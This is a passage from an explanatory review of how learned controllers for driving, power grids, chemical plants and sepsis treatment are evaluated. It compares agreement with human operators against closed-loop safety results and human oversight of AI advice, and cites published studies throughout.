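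The behaviour cloning loss, summed over a run, measures how well the policy predicts the human's whole sequence of actions. If the human follows the same rule at every step, a recorded run of 100 steps contains 100 examples of that rule, and these extra examples make up for the extra chances of error in a longer run. The share of runs in which the policy departs from the human's actions then depends on the number of recorded runs and the complexity of the rule, and need not rise with run length. The policy's total shortfall in performance relative to the human grows with the run length $T$ instead of $T^2$.

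The result requires that the learned policy can represent the human's rule. If a controller's inputs show an ambulance only as a big white car, it cannot represent the rule of a driver who pulls over for ambulances. The guarantee also needs more data when an operator acts differently on different nights, and it concerns average cost, which a rare pump failure barely affects.

Valve positions and steering angles add another difficulty. A controller with three possible actions can copy the operator exactly, but one that chooses a steering angle is always off by some small amount. What matters is whether the system and the controller together shrink the resulting deviation or enlarge it. Suppose each decision adds an error $e$ of 0.1 millimetres to a car's position, and the existing deviation $d_t$ changes by a factor $\lambda$ at each step:

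$$d_{t+1}=\lambda d_t+e$$

After 100 steps, the car's deviation is about 1 millimetre if $\lambda$ is 0.9, 10 millimetres if it is 1, and almost 14 metres if it is 1.1. An open-loop test would give the same error of 0.1 millimetres per step in all three cases.

The factor by which error grows depends partly on how the controller reacts when it is slightly off course, and a log of careful operation contains little information about that. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that the error can grow exponentially even if disturbances to the system die out by themselves and the human acts smoothly and predictably. Their result covers any method that learns only from the human's data and produces a similarly smooth policy. It doesn't cover data that spread widely enough around the human's usual path, or less simple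 policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time. The proof shows that such systems exist, but finding the growth rate for a particular car or reactor takes closed-loop tests.

### Displacement error and driving

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner et al., 2023) used the nuPlan driving benchmark, which supports both open-loop and closed-loop tests, and found no meaningful correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving quality. In that year's nuPlan challenge, the planner that came first in the open-loop test did poorly in the closed-loop test.

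Zhiqi Li and colleagues (2024) showed that a small network could match the best open-loop results on the nuScenes dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration. A plausible reason is that the car's motion in the log already reflects the driver's decisions. A car that is slowing down for a pedestrian will probably keep slowing down, so the network can predict the rest of the braking without detecting the pedestrian. In a closed-loop test, the network would have to start the braking itself.

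These results are old for this field, but newer systems seem to have the same problem. Guan and colleagues conclude that displacement error alone is limited evidence of safe driving.

### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

A rule-based safety score may predict closed-loop driving better than displacement does. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results from NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. NAVSIM scores four-second plans in recorded scenes. In Bench2Drive, planners drive 220 short routes in a simulator where other traffic reacts.

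NAVSIM's original score is

$$\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

NC covers avoiding collisions that would be the planner's fault, and DAC covers staying on the drivable part of the road. TTC rewards keeping enough time before a possible collision, C rewards comfort, and EP rewards progress. A plan with 80% of the available progress and full marks for everything else scores (5 + 2 + 4) / 12, or 92%. If the same plan leaves the road, DAC is zero, which makes the whole score zero.

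Bench2Drive's main measure, the driving score, multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each offence. A car that completes its route but hits another vehicle (a factor of 0.6) and runs a red light (0.7) scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

Wang and colleagues first compared displacement error with driving score for seven planners. If the error measure is useful, smaller errors should go with better driving, giving a rank correlation near −1. They report −0.36, which they describe as no significant correlation, but the seven pairs of numbers they print give −0.14. TCP had by far the largest error and the worst driving score. Without it, the correlation is +0.37, so larger errors tended to go with better driving among the other six planners.

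NAVSIM's score did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving score across eight planners, where +1 would be perfect. The comparison is loose because only three planners, shown in the table, appear in both samples, and the two samples used different versions of the driving score.

| Planner | Displacement error | NAVSIM score | Driving score in the displacement sample | Driving score in the NAVSIM sample |
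|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 83.4 | 37.7 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 86.5 | 52.8 | 60.0 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 88.6 | 65.9 | 73.9 |

NAVSIM ranks the three planners correctly, while displacement ranks them in exactly the reverse order. But with three planners, a random ranking would match any given order one time in six.

Both full samples are also very small. With seven planners, a correlation of −0.14 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.8 to 0.7, so displacement could still be a fairly good predictor across planners in general. The interval for the NAVSIM score is roughly 0.5 to 0.98. Driving scores vary by about 5 points between runs of the same planner, and most published figures come from a single run. The planners differ in their cameras, networks and training data.

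The more successful predictor scores a plan on safety, comfort and progress rather than on resemblance to a human, so a plan can get full marks on a path that no human would choose. The human driver affects the newer version of the score mainly by exempting some violations, since a planner loses nothing for breaking a rule that the recorded driver also broke. The results therefore support judging plans by their likely consequences, but give little support for judging them by agreement with humans.

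Progress was the best single predictor of the driving score, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions. All eight planners scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on collisions, so that measure barely distinguished them. The driving score also rewards completing the route, so a car that stopped at the first junction would do badly even if it never hit anything. The higher correlation therefore doesn't show that progress matters more for safety.

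The planner SafeDrive scored best on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, yet came fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving. That explanation doesn't fit their data well, because under the scoring rules used for these eight results, slow driving is reported separately and the time limit is relaxed. Wang and colleagues also suggest a "snowball effect", in which a slightly slow car misses a green light, waits through the red and falls further behind. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

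### Comparisons within one family of models

Waymo researchers found a closer link between open-loop and closed-loop results. As Wang and colleagues describe it, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained versions of one design with different amounts of data and computing power. Open-loop loss and the rate of closed-loop failures fell together along a predictable curve:

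$$\eta(C)=aC^{b}+K_\eta$$

Here $C$ is the amount of computing power used in training, $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, and $K_\eta$ is a floor that more computing power does not remove. Suppose $a$ is 8, $b$ is −0.5 and the floor is 1 failure per thousand kilometres. Failures would fall from 9 to 5 with four times the computing power and to 3 with sixteen times, but never below 1.

The relationship did not hold across different designs. This is consistent with the weak results for displacement, because the seven planners in that comparison all had different designs. When larger versions of one model have a lower loss, they probably make the same kinds of mistake less often. Two different designs can have the same loss but make different mistakes, and some mistakes are much harder to recover from.

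A developer can therefore reasonably use open-loop loss to choose between two sizes of the same model, once closed-loop tests have established the curve for that family. A regulator comparing two manufacturers cannot rely on it in the same way. The curve also describes overall failure rates, which can keep falling even if the model does not improve in a particular rare state.

### Simple turns

Leading driving models can score close to human drivers on NAVSIM and still fail at ordinary 90-degree turns. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six released models on 269 turns they collected from AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, three simulators that reconstruct realistic scenes from recorded drives. The table shows the four models with a score on the newer version of NAVSIM, and the share of turns each completed.

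| | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

On turns in NAVSIM, these four models succeeded 86–95% of the time, even under a stricter rule than the one for the closed-loop tests. The model with the lowest NAVSIM score had the highest average success rate in the simulators. The comparison with Bench2Drive suggests that NAVSIM may still separate weak planners from strong ones, but its scores poorly predicted which of these leading models could turn.

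When the car failed a turn, it most often left the road or ran into something beside it. It hit another vehicle in only about one failed turn in ten. On Odyssey, four of the models, including the one that Gao and colleagues trained, completed 87–91% of equally long stretches of straight road but only 33–56% of turns.

A controller's success rate in closed loop also depends on the simulator. Models whose developers had trained or tested them on one of the three simulators completed an average of 64% of turns on that simulator and 36% on the other two.

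Gao and colleagues compared the plans that the controller garage made at a human driver's recorded positions with those it made at positions it had reached itself. They checked where it planned to be two seconds later. Inside junctions, the planned position was more than a metre from the human path in 2–3% of frames at the recorded positions, and in 12% when garage had driven there itself. Some of the increase is automatic, because a car that is already half a metre off the path can drift less before it passes the one-metre limit. Even so, testing only the recorded positions would have revealed only a fifth or a quarter of the departures.

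To find the cause, Gao and colleagues started the same HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different positions and speeds. Most models succeeded from some starts and failed from others on 23–41% of turns. The models corrected most of the initial differences on the approach, and the successful and failed runs still looked much alike ten metres before the junction. They diverged inside the junction, where the car's heading drifted in the failed runs and the model corrected it too little.

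Two experiments support this account. Turning the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to the junction made garage fail 3 of 17 turns that it otherwise completed, and made WA-JEPA fail 14 of 44. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs across three models. Gao and colleagues then rotated each plan in 71 failed turns to cancel the car's heading error, which rescued 36 of the turns. Rotating the plans by the same angle in a random direction rescued 3.

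The typical correction was 0.7 degrees on AlpaSim and 1.8 degrees on Odyssey. A 1-degree error in a straight 20-metre plan displaces the far end by 35 centimetres and the plan as a whole by about 17 centimetres on average. The planners in the Waymo challenge had average displacements of more than two metres, so an error this small would hardly affect their scores. The error matters on a turn because the model repeats it with every new plan.

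Training on states the controller itself reached helped. Gao and colleagues started with a lane-keeping model that completed 19% of AlpaSim turns. Further training on human driving logs raised this to 51%. They then used DAgger, with software labelling each state with a path back to the human driver's line, and the success rate rose to 76%. Leaving out the labels for states the model reached lowered the success rate by 9 to 15 percentage points on each of the three simulators, so these labels account for only part of the improvement.

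Training the model to recover after being pushed off course was less useful. A model with this extra training handled 23 of 27 artificial disturbances, compared with 14 for a model trained equally long without them. But it was no better at turns when it wasn't pushed, and its completion rate on HUGSIM was 17 percentage points lower. A controller can learn to undo a standard push and still be unable to correct errors that come from its own driving. Staged tests could miss this failure because they also place the controller in states that someone else chose.

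There is a similar gap in emergencies. Gao and colleagues cite tests modelled on official crash-safety scenarios, in which a vehicle ahead has stopped, is approaching head-on or is crossing. UniAD collided in 89% of runs and another learned planner, VAD, in 93%. In a second set of tests, covering 28 kinds of event, the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases and a rule-based planner in 81%. Policies with better open-loop scores did not reliably do better in these tests either.

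### Missed choices on a power grid

Disagreement can also overstate the danger. In *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024) trained a network to copy two expert computer programs that run a simulated grid with 14 substations. The results therefore concern imitation in general and do not show how well a network copies human dispatchers.

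A power line that carries too much current overheats and shuts down, which pushes its load onto other lines and can start a chain of failures. The experts prevent this by changing how lines, generators and customers connect inside a substation. One expert simulates every possible change and picks the one that most reduces the load on the busiest line. The other also prepares for the loss of any single line in a set. Both act only when a line reaches 97% of its capacity.

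On test data, the network chose the same action as the expert 76.4% of the time. The table shows how often each controller got through a day without a blackout. The last column gives the results for days when a program twice disabled a randomly chosen line for four hours.

| Controller | No outages | Random outages |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 59.8% | 46.6% |
| Expert that considers only the present load | 99.7% | 81.8% |
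| Expert that also prepares for a line failure | 100% | 92.4% |
| Network alone | 96.3% | 86.3% |
| Network, with a simulation check on each action | 99.0% | 89.6% |
| Network, with the check and the second expert as backup | 99.97% | 95.2% |

The network missed the expert's choice almost a quarter of the time but failed on fewer than 4% of days without outages, partly because many of its alternatives were probably just as good. The experts could also use forecasts of supply and demand, which the network did not receive, so states that gave the network nearly the same inputs might have called for different actions. The network matched the expert 93% of the time when the most similar recorded state had the same expert action, and 44% of the time when it had a different one.

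Errors also had little time to accumulate. The second expert took 51,716 actions in about 28,000 simulated days, fewer than two a day, and the grid returned to its standard layout every night. If the 76.4% match rate also applied on days without outages, the network would have disagreed with this expert about 44 times in 100 days and failed on about 4 of those days. A driving model that makes several plans a second has far more chances to compound its errors.

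A few disagreements mattered a great deal. De Jong and colleagues found that on some days a single bad action caused the network to fail. They cut the failure rate on days without outages from 3.7% to about 1% by simulating each proposed action and doing nothing if it would overload a line further. The agreement score did not show which disagreements needed this check.

The network's training data contained no random outages, so its 86.3% is some evidence of how an imitator performs in conditions it wasn't trained on. It even beat one of the experts it had copied. But the program disabled only lines that had also been out of service, for whole days, in part of the training data, so the network had trained on all of those weakened grids and only the sudden loss of a line was new.

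Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, went further and trained networks on several acceptable actions per state. They used a simulated grid with 118 substations and an expert that always chose the action with the lowest maximum load. If $\rho_a$ is the highest load on any line after action $a$, as a share of its capacity, the training target for that action is

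$$\frac{e^{(1-\rho_a)/0.01}}{\sum_{a'}e^{(1-\rho_{a'})/0.01}}$$

For example, if three actions would leave the busiest line at 85%, 86% and 95% of its capacity, their targets are 73%, 27% and almost zero. An ordinary imitator would learn that the first action is right and the other two are equally wrong.

On a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and getting through every test week scores 80, the expert scored 37.9. Two networks trained on the expert's single choices scored 37.5 and 38.3. Networks of the same two types trained on the graded targets scored 40.7 and 43.8. All four networks could simulate their proposals before acting, so the difference comes from what they learned to propose. Copying an expert's exact choices can therefore be a worse training goal than learning which choices would work, though Hassouna and colleagues don't report how often any network agreed with the expert.

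### Handing back control

A controller that completes its task may still leave the system in a state that the next person cannot manage. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) checks for this in a test of the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and drives away forwards. AI language models had tuned the controller's timing over repeated simulated attempts, with a reported success rate of 90.11%. The controller did not learn from human drivers.

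The test requires the car's heading to change by 170 to 190 degrees while the controller is active. For the last half second before the controller hands back control, the car must also rotate at no more than 20 degrees per second and slide at an angle of no more than 15 degrees, so that normal driving can resume.

The car completed the turn in 215 of 1,152 simulated trials (18.7%). In 195 of those (16.9% of all trials), it was also ready to hand back control. The other 20 completed turns, about one in eleven, failed the requirement for a stable hand-back. Most of the fall from 90% came from the changed conditions.

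The controller is less fragile than that fall suggests. The trials varied the controller's own settings for when to begin steering and straightening, as well as the weather and the starting conditions. Half of the twelve combinations of settings never passed. The best combination passed 56% of the time, or 75% excluding trials that began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road. Every trial with that short a wait failed, probably because the car was still bouncing on its suspension.

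The choice of measure also changed which settings looked best. The test software's own score allowed 25 degrees of error and kept measuring after the hand-back. The highest score, 54%, went to a combination of settings that never completed the turn under the stricter test. The car typically stopped turning at about 158 degrees and coasted the rest of the way after the hand-back. An agreement test that compared only the final heading with a human driver's would also credit the controller for this coasting.

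Chandra Shekar and colleagues also carried out two J-turns with a real car, which turned through 179 and 171 degrees. These turns support the simulator's prediction that a slow turn can be completed, but they also exposed a fault in the simulator. Its car leaned only about a tenth as much as the real one despite several times the sideways acceleration, which is physically implausible. The real turns were also much slower than the simulated ones, so they are weak evidence about whether a car would settle in time for a driver to take over after a fast turn.

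## Whether the human action in a rare state is the safe one

A controller that always does what a competent operator would do, including in the states its own actions lead to, is exactly as safe as that operator. This is usually reassuring in everyday states, where operators have had many chances to learn which actions cause trouble, but they have had few such chances in rare states. Their usual response to a rare state may come from a good procedure or from a habit that nobody has had reason to question.

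### Four combinations of agreement and safety

A controller can both agree with a human and be safe. For example, when a traffic signal loses power, California law requires drivers to treat the junction as if it had stop signs on every side. A self-driving car that stops, waits its turn and crosses does what a careful human driver does.

A controller can also be unsafe when it agrees with a human. In intensive care, a clinician and a recommendation system may both leave a patient with dangerously low blood pressure almost untreated, and an agreement test would score this as a success.

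A learned controller can act differently from human operators and still be safe. At the butadiene plant in Yokkaichi, the controller moved valves in ways that surprised the operators, yet it ran for 35 days without a manual takeover. In such cases, the human's action may have been just as good, or the controller may have avoided a human mistake. Either way, the difference lowers the controller's agreement score.

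Finally, a controller can differ from the human operator and be unsafe. In the simulated start-ups of Chan and colleagues, for example, a controller set the coolant to 400 K and caused a thermal runaway.

How much agreement reveals about safety depends on how often the human action is unsafe. Let $h$ be the share of states in which the human acts unsafely, $c$ the same share for the controller, and $m$ the share in which the two actions are identical. Where the actions are identical, they are equally safe. Only the remaining $1-m$ of states can make the two shares differ, so

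$$h-(1-m)\;\le\;c\;\le\;h+(1-m)$$

If operators act unsafely in 2% of states and the controller matches them in 90%, the controller acts unsafely in between 0% and 12% of states. If operators act unsafely in half of a group of rare states, the same agreement puts the controller between 40% and 60%. Raising agreement to 99% would narrow that range to 49–51%, so the controller would still act unsafely in about half of those states. To use agreement as evidence of safety, an evaluator therefore needs to estimate how often the operators act unsafely, judging their actions against something other than human practice.

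### Four hazards in the treatment of sepsis

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, assessed the safety of the AI Clinician, the sepsis treatment system, using AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems). This safety-engineering method starts from the hazards of the whole system and works back to requirements for the learned part. They used expert opinion and medical literature to define four hazardous actions, two that give too little treatment and two that give too much. They then counted these actions among 984,269 recorded decisions from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records.

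The definitions use two pressures, both in millimetres of mercury. Mean arterial pressure is the average blood pressure over a heartbeat. Central venous pressure is measured in the large veins near the heart and roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation.

| Hazardous action | State in which it is hazardous | Decisions in that state | Clinicians took the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | Arterial pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
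| Maximum vasopressor dose | Arterial pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid | Arterial pressure at most 55, venous pressure at most 5 | 661 | 356 (53.9%) |
| Maximum fluid dose | Arterial pressure at least 75, venous pressure at least 15, more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

Clinicians took one of these actions in only 2.2% of all decisions, but the rate varied widely among the four states. By these definitions, copying clinicians is nearly always safe in the most common state, high arterial pressure. In the three less common states, clinicians took the hazardous action between 37% and 54% of the time, which an evaluator who looked only at the average would miss. Four hazards are too few to show that practice generally gets worse as states get rarer, and the definitions themselves may account for part of the difference.

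The AI Clinician chose the hazardous action less often than clinicians in all four cases. Doctors disagree on what counts as low or high blood pressure, so Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison over a range of thresholds. The difference was statistically significant for every hazard except the rarest, withholding fluid when both pressures are low. That case had only 661 decisions, so a gap had to reach about 5.4 percentage points, or 36 decisions, to be significant in their test. For the 29,089 low-pressure decisions, a gap of 0.8 points was enough. The test also treats every decision as independent, although many concern the same patient, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-values indicate.

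### How much safer the AI's choices were

Overall, the AI Clinician would have taken 20,079 hazardous actions, about 7% fewer than the 21,489 that clinicians took. Festor and colleagues then retrained the system, subtracting 30 points from the reward, a penalty they chose by trial and error, whenever a decision in the training data met one of the four definitions of hazardous. The retrained system chose 18,929 hazardous actions, 12% fewer than clinicians, and recommended low doses of vasopressors more often.

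These totals imply that the AI also left many patients with low blood pressure almost untreated. Festor and colleagues show the AI's rate for each hazard only in charts, but the counts give a lower limit if they use the same thresholds as the charts. Since the AI did better than clinicians on every hazard, the last three rows of the table account for at most 2,986 + 356 + 3,517 = 6,859 of its 20,079 hazardous choices. The first row must therefore account for at least 13,220, or 45% of the low-pressure decisions. The same reasoning gives at least 41% for the retrained system.

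The totals don't show how often the AI and the clinician took the same hazardous action. All 20,079 of the AI's hazardous choices might match the clinicians', in which case the AI avoided 1,410 human mistakes and added none. Or hardly any might match, in which case the AI avoided nearly all of the clinicians' hazardous actions but introduced about as many of its own. The published rates fit both cases, but a supervising doctor would probably catch far more of the AI's mistakes in the second.

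Festor and colleagues also estimated the value of each policy by off-policy evaluation, with a median of 99.5 for the original system, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the clinicians. Some of the drop from 99.5 to 90 comes from including the penalties in the new reward. They conclude that safety improved with little loss of performance. That conclusion is subject to the weaknesses of off-policy evaluation, and the count of hazardous actions is better evidence than the value estimates.

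### Whether the hazardous actions were really mistakes

One objection is that the people who set the thresholds had an interest in the result, since three of the AI Clinician's five creators were on the team. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of hazards may look arbitrary, but say it follows directly from the system's two drugs, each of which a doctor can underdose or overdose. Clinicians refined the definitions over several rounds, and the comparison came out the same way across a range of blood pressure thresholds, so one convenient cut-off is unlikely to have produced the result. A convenient choice of hazards still could have, because the team did not test the AI on several other hazards that it says a finished system would have to avoid, such as giving rapid infusions of fluid to patients with heart failure.

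A more serious objection is that clinicians may have had good reasons that the database does not record, such as a family's decision to stop treatment. Doctors may also use vasopressors to keep blood pressure deliberately high after some kinds of brain haemorrhage. Festor and colleagues excluded patients whose treatment had been limited or withdrawn, but accept that some remained. They suggest most of the other hazardous actions came from circumstances such as time pressure or a lack of resources.

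To look for reasons, the team trained a separate model to predict which decisions would count as hazardous. Clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. They may have judged that these patients could tolerate low pressure for a while. Sicker patients more often received high vasopressor doses despite high blood pressure, possibly because they had needed the dose earlier and nobody had reduced it since. This suggests that clinicians left low pressure untreated deliberately but kept doses high by oversight, although it doesn't prove either.

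Even if leaving low pressure untreated was right for the patient in half of the 15,630 cases, clinicians would still have taken the hazardous action in 7,815 of the 21,274 decisions left after excluding those justified cases, or 37%. Nobody knows how many of the cases were justified, and the study did not measure whether patients did worse after the actions it calls hazardous. The labels are based on medical reasoning about what low pressure or excess fluid does to organs.

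Clinicians' unrecorded reasons also weaken the case for the AI. If a clinician was right to withhold treatment and the AI recommended it, the AI's mistake appears in the study as an improvement. The retraining penalty would then teach the system to avoid withholding treatment, even though that is the right choice for some patients. The study is therefore fairly strong evidence that clinicians' usual action in a rare state can't be assumed safe, but weaker evidence that the AI's action is safer.

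### Whether clinicians catch unsafe advice

In practice a doctor would see the AI's advice and could refuse it. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested this safeguard with 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward. Each physician examined six patients, represented by a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor and paper notes, while a researcher played the nurse. For each patient, the physician chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation on a screen and chose again. They also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

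The researchers wrote all the advice themselves. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. Physicians stopped the unsafe advice in 83% of 76 trials. In all but six of the trials (92%), they either stopped it or asked for a senior colleague's opinion. In some trials with unsafe advice, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind, but succeeded only 5% of the time.

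Physicians also stopped 29% of the safe advice. Similarly, air traffic controllers in the MUFASA experiment rejected a quarter of their own past solutions. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that advice is unsafe, especially when unsafe advice is rare. If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe, 1,000 recommendations would include 10 unsafe ones. Physicians would stop about 8 of those and 287 of the 990 safe ones, so only about 3% of refusals would prevent something unsafe. Physicians who refuse good advice that often may lose its benefit, and those who learn that their refusals are usually unnecessary may start to accept more advice.

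The 19 physicians with usable data from eye-tracking glasses looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, but did not look back more often at the patient's chart or monitor. This suggests that they recognised a strange dose from the number alone. That is plausible because the doses defined as unsafe were extreme, which the researchers note may have inflated the share of unsafe advice that physicians stopped. Advice to do almost nothing for a patient with low blood pressure would be harder to catch, because it resembles what clinicians did in more than half of the recorded cases. The physicians were also under no time pressure and knew that the system had never been tested on live patients.

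### The human driver's own score

In driving, the people who judge a planner's path can also judge the recorded driver's. Waymo's rare-scene dataset, WOD-E2E, does this with the Rater Feedback Score, which depends on how close a path comes to ones that people have rated. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a paper from the Qwen Team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, cites Rowe and colleagues for the human driver's score of 8.13 out of 10 on the validation scenes.

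A score of 8.13 is well above the 6 that marks a safe and feasible path, but it is an average and can include scenes with much lower scores. A driver who scored 9 in five scenes out of six and received the minimum of 4 in the sixth would average 8.17. Drivers may also have lost points either because raters disliked what they did or because they took a good path that was unlike any of the three the raters scored. In some scenes, the "human driver" may have been Waymo's own software.

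The Qwen-Drive planner scored 7.95 on the validation scenes after learning from recorded drives. Its developers then trained it further by reinforcement learning, using the ratings of 479 of these scenes as part of the reward. Its score rose to 8.45, which was higher than the human driver's, but the planner had trained on those scenes. The developers describe the result as successful optimisation on the training scenes and do not claim that the planner generalises beyond human driving. On the separate test scenes, its score rose only from 7.78 to 7.91, and the paper reports no human score for those scenes.

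The displacement figures also suggest that the planner had learned the particular scenes in the validation set. Its average distance from the reference path over five seconds fell from 2.31 to 1.27 metres on those scenes, but stayed at about 2.7 metres on the test scenes.

The same planner did much less well in closed-loop simulation, where its actions affected what happened next. In 916 scenarios in the AlpaSim simulator, it left the road in 12% and had an at-fault close encounter in 11%. Reinforcement learning had halved the off-road rate from 24%, while average progress along the route fell from 54% to 48%, so the extra training appears to have made the planner more cautious. These results show that a planner can exceed the human score on rated paths and still drive much less safely than a person.

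### Comparing outcomes with a reference driver

Regulators and some developers ask whether a competent driver would have avoided a given collision, and require the automated system to do at least as well. This lets them skip the question of which action a human would take.

Waymo's reference driver is NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), a computer model that sets a higher standard than the average driver meets. It estimates when a sober, fully attentive driver would recognise that another road user is behaving unexpectedly, and then simulates braking or steering. An evaluator runs the same conflict once with the model and once with the automated system, and compares collisions and the risk of injury. In 2022 Waymo reported that the model avoided 62.5% of a set of reconstructed fatal crashes and its own system 75%. The set was small and Waymo ran both simulations, so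 the gap between the two is weak evidence. The 62.5% also means that more than a third of these crashes would have happened even with a perfectly attentive human driver.

United Nations Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Its guidance on critical situations uses a model of a careful driver responding to a vehicle that cuts in. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. The automated system must avoid any collision that this driver would avoid.

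For example, suppose a vehicle cuts in while travelling 10 metres per second slower than the car behind it, and keeps its speed. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the reference driver begins to brake, by 5.5 metres while the braking builds up, and by 3.9 metres before the two speeds are equal, so the reference driver needs a gap of about 21 metres to avoid a collision. A system that hits a vehicle that cut in 25 metres ahead has failed. If the vehicle cut in 15 metres ahead, the collision counts as unpreventable because the reference driver would have crashed too.

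The newer United Nations rules extend the competent-driver standard to automated driving more generally. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Neither standard specifies how well such a driver would perform in a particular rare conflict. When another vehicle cuts in, engineers can express that performance as a few reaction times, but for a flock of birds or a marathon crossing a construction zone, someone would have to build and defend a new model.

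Outcome comparisons don't penalize harmless differences, but they excuse a crash that the reference driver would also have had, even if a machine could have prevented it. They also begin only once a conflict exists, so evaluators have to count conflicts as well. A system that follows so closely that it faces twice as many dangerous cut-ins could handle each one slightly better than a person, pass every test, and still have more collisions.

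### Departing from advice in a control room

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* takes the machine's action as the reference and examines human departures from it. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 participants run a simulated formaldehyde plant through three faults. In the first, a tank's automatic pressure control failed. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and its backup started slowly. The third was a temperature fault that the operator couldn't fix from the control room and that led to a flood of alarms. About half had only on-screen procedures. The others also saw AI advice that named the likely cause and gave an exact control setting worked out by reinforcement learning.

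Among participants who received the advice, those who departed further from the suggested settings took longer to bring the plant back to normal and were less likely to recover it well. Abbas and colleagues also report that larger departures were associated with worse consequences, which could include a plant shutdown or an overheated reactor. They take this as support for their assumption that the advice was optimal.

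The correlation between following the advice and recovering faster can't establish that the advice caused the faster recovery. A confused participant will probably choose settings far from the advice and also recover slowly, even if the advice is only mediocre. A fault that has already escalated may also make the suggested setting harder to follow. If following the advice improved results, the group that received it should have done clearly better than the group without it. Participants with the advice reacted and recovered faster and had fewer alarms, but the consequences and the quality of recovery were nearly the same in both groups. The paper's results section reports better overall performance for the group without AI, while its discussion reports better overall performance for the group with AI.

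Individual participants don't all fit the pattern either. In two of the three pairs that Abbas and colleagues describe in detail, the person who followed the suggested settings more closely recovered better. In the third, the participant who followed them less closely during the first critical alarm recovered faster, worked more accurately and had milder consequences. The participants were also students with little knowledge of process control. An experienced operator who departs from the advice may have noticed something the model left out, so the correlation could be weaker or reversed in a real control room.

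### Doing better than the log

HOFLON is a controller that was designed to improve on past operation. Durkin and colleagues tested it on two simulated tasks, starting up the polymerisation reactor and switching a paper machine to a heavier grade. At each step it chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\hat Q(s_k,a)-\lambda_1\,\phi(s_k,a)-\lambda_2\lVert a-a_{k-1}\rVert^2$$

where $\hat Q$ is the predicted long-term reward in the current state $s_k$, and $\phi$ measures how unlike the log the state and action are together. The last term discourages sudden changes from the previous action $a_{k-1}$. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties.

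The reactor's value for $\lambda_1$ is 0.08. Suppose a familiar action has a predicted reward of 4.0 and a $\phi$ of 0, a slightly unfamiliar one has a reward of 4.3 and a $\phi$ of 1, and a very unfamiliar one has a reward of 4.5 and a $\phi$ of 10. Without the last term, their totals are 4.0, 4.22 and 3.7, so HOFLON chooses the slightly unfamiliar action. It can depart slightly from the log when the predicted gain is large enough, but here it rejects the larger departure despite its higher predicted reward.

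Over 100 simulated runs of each task, HOFLON's average reward, the chosen measure of performance, was higher than that of the best run in the log, so its behaviour differed from every recorded run. Durkin and colleagues attribute part of its advantage over implicit Q-learning to its slightly unfamiliar actions. Implicit Q-learning stayed closer to the data and, on the reactor, did worse on average than the logged controllers. An agreement test would therefore have favoured implicit Q-learning, even though its results were poorer.

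Three features of the experiment limit what it implies about safety. Simple automatic controllers had again produced the "historical" runs, so the results don't show that HOFLON can beat an expert operator. The reward covers closeness to the target, progress towards it and smooth adjustments, with no separate penalty for a runaway. The test runs used the same range of starting conditions and the same measurement noise as the log. HOFLON found better actions in these familiar conditions, but the experiment doesn't show how it would respond to a failed coolant pump. Chan and colleagues later had mixed results with a penalty similar to HOFLON's, which is also a reason for caution.

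### The San Francisco blackout

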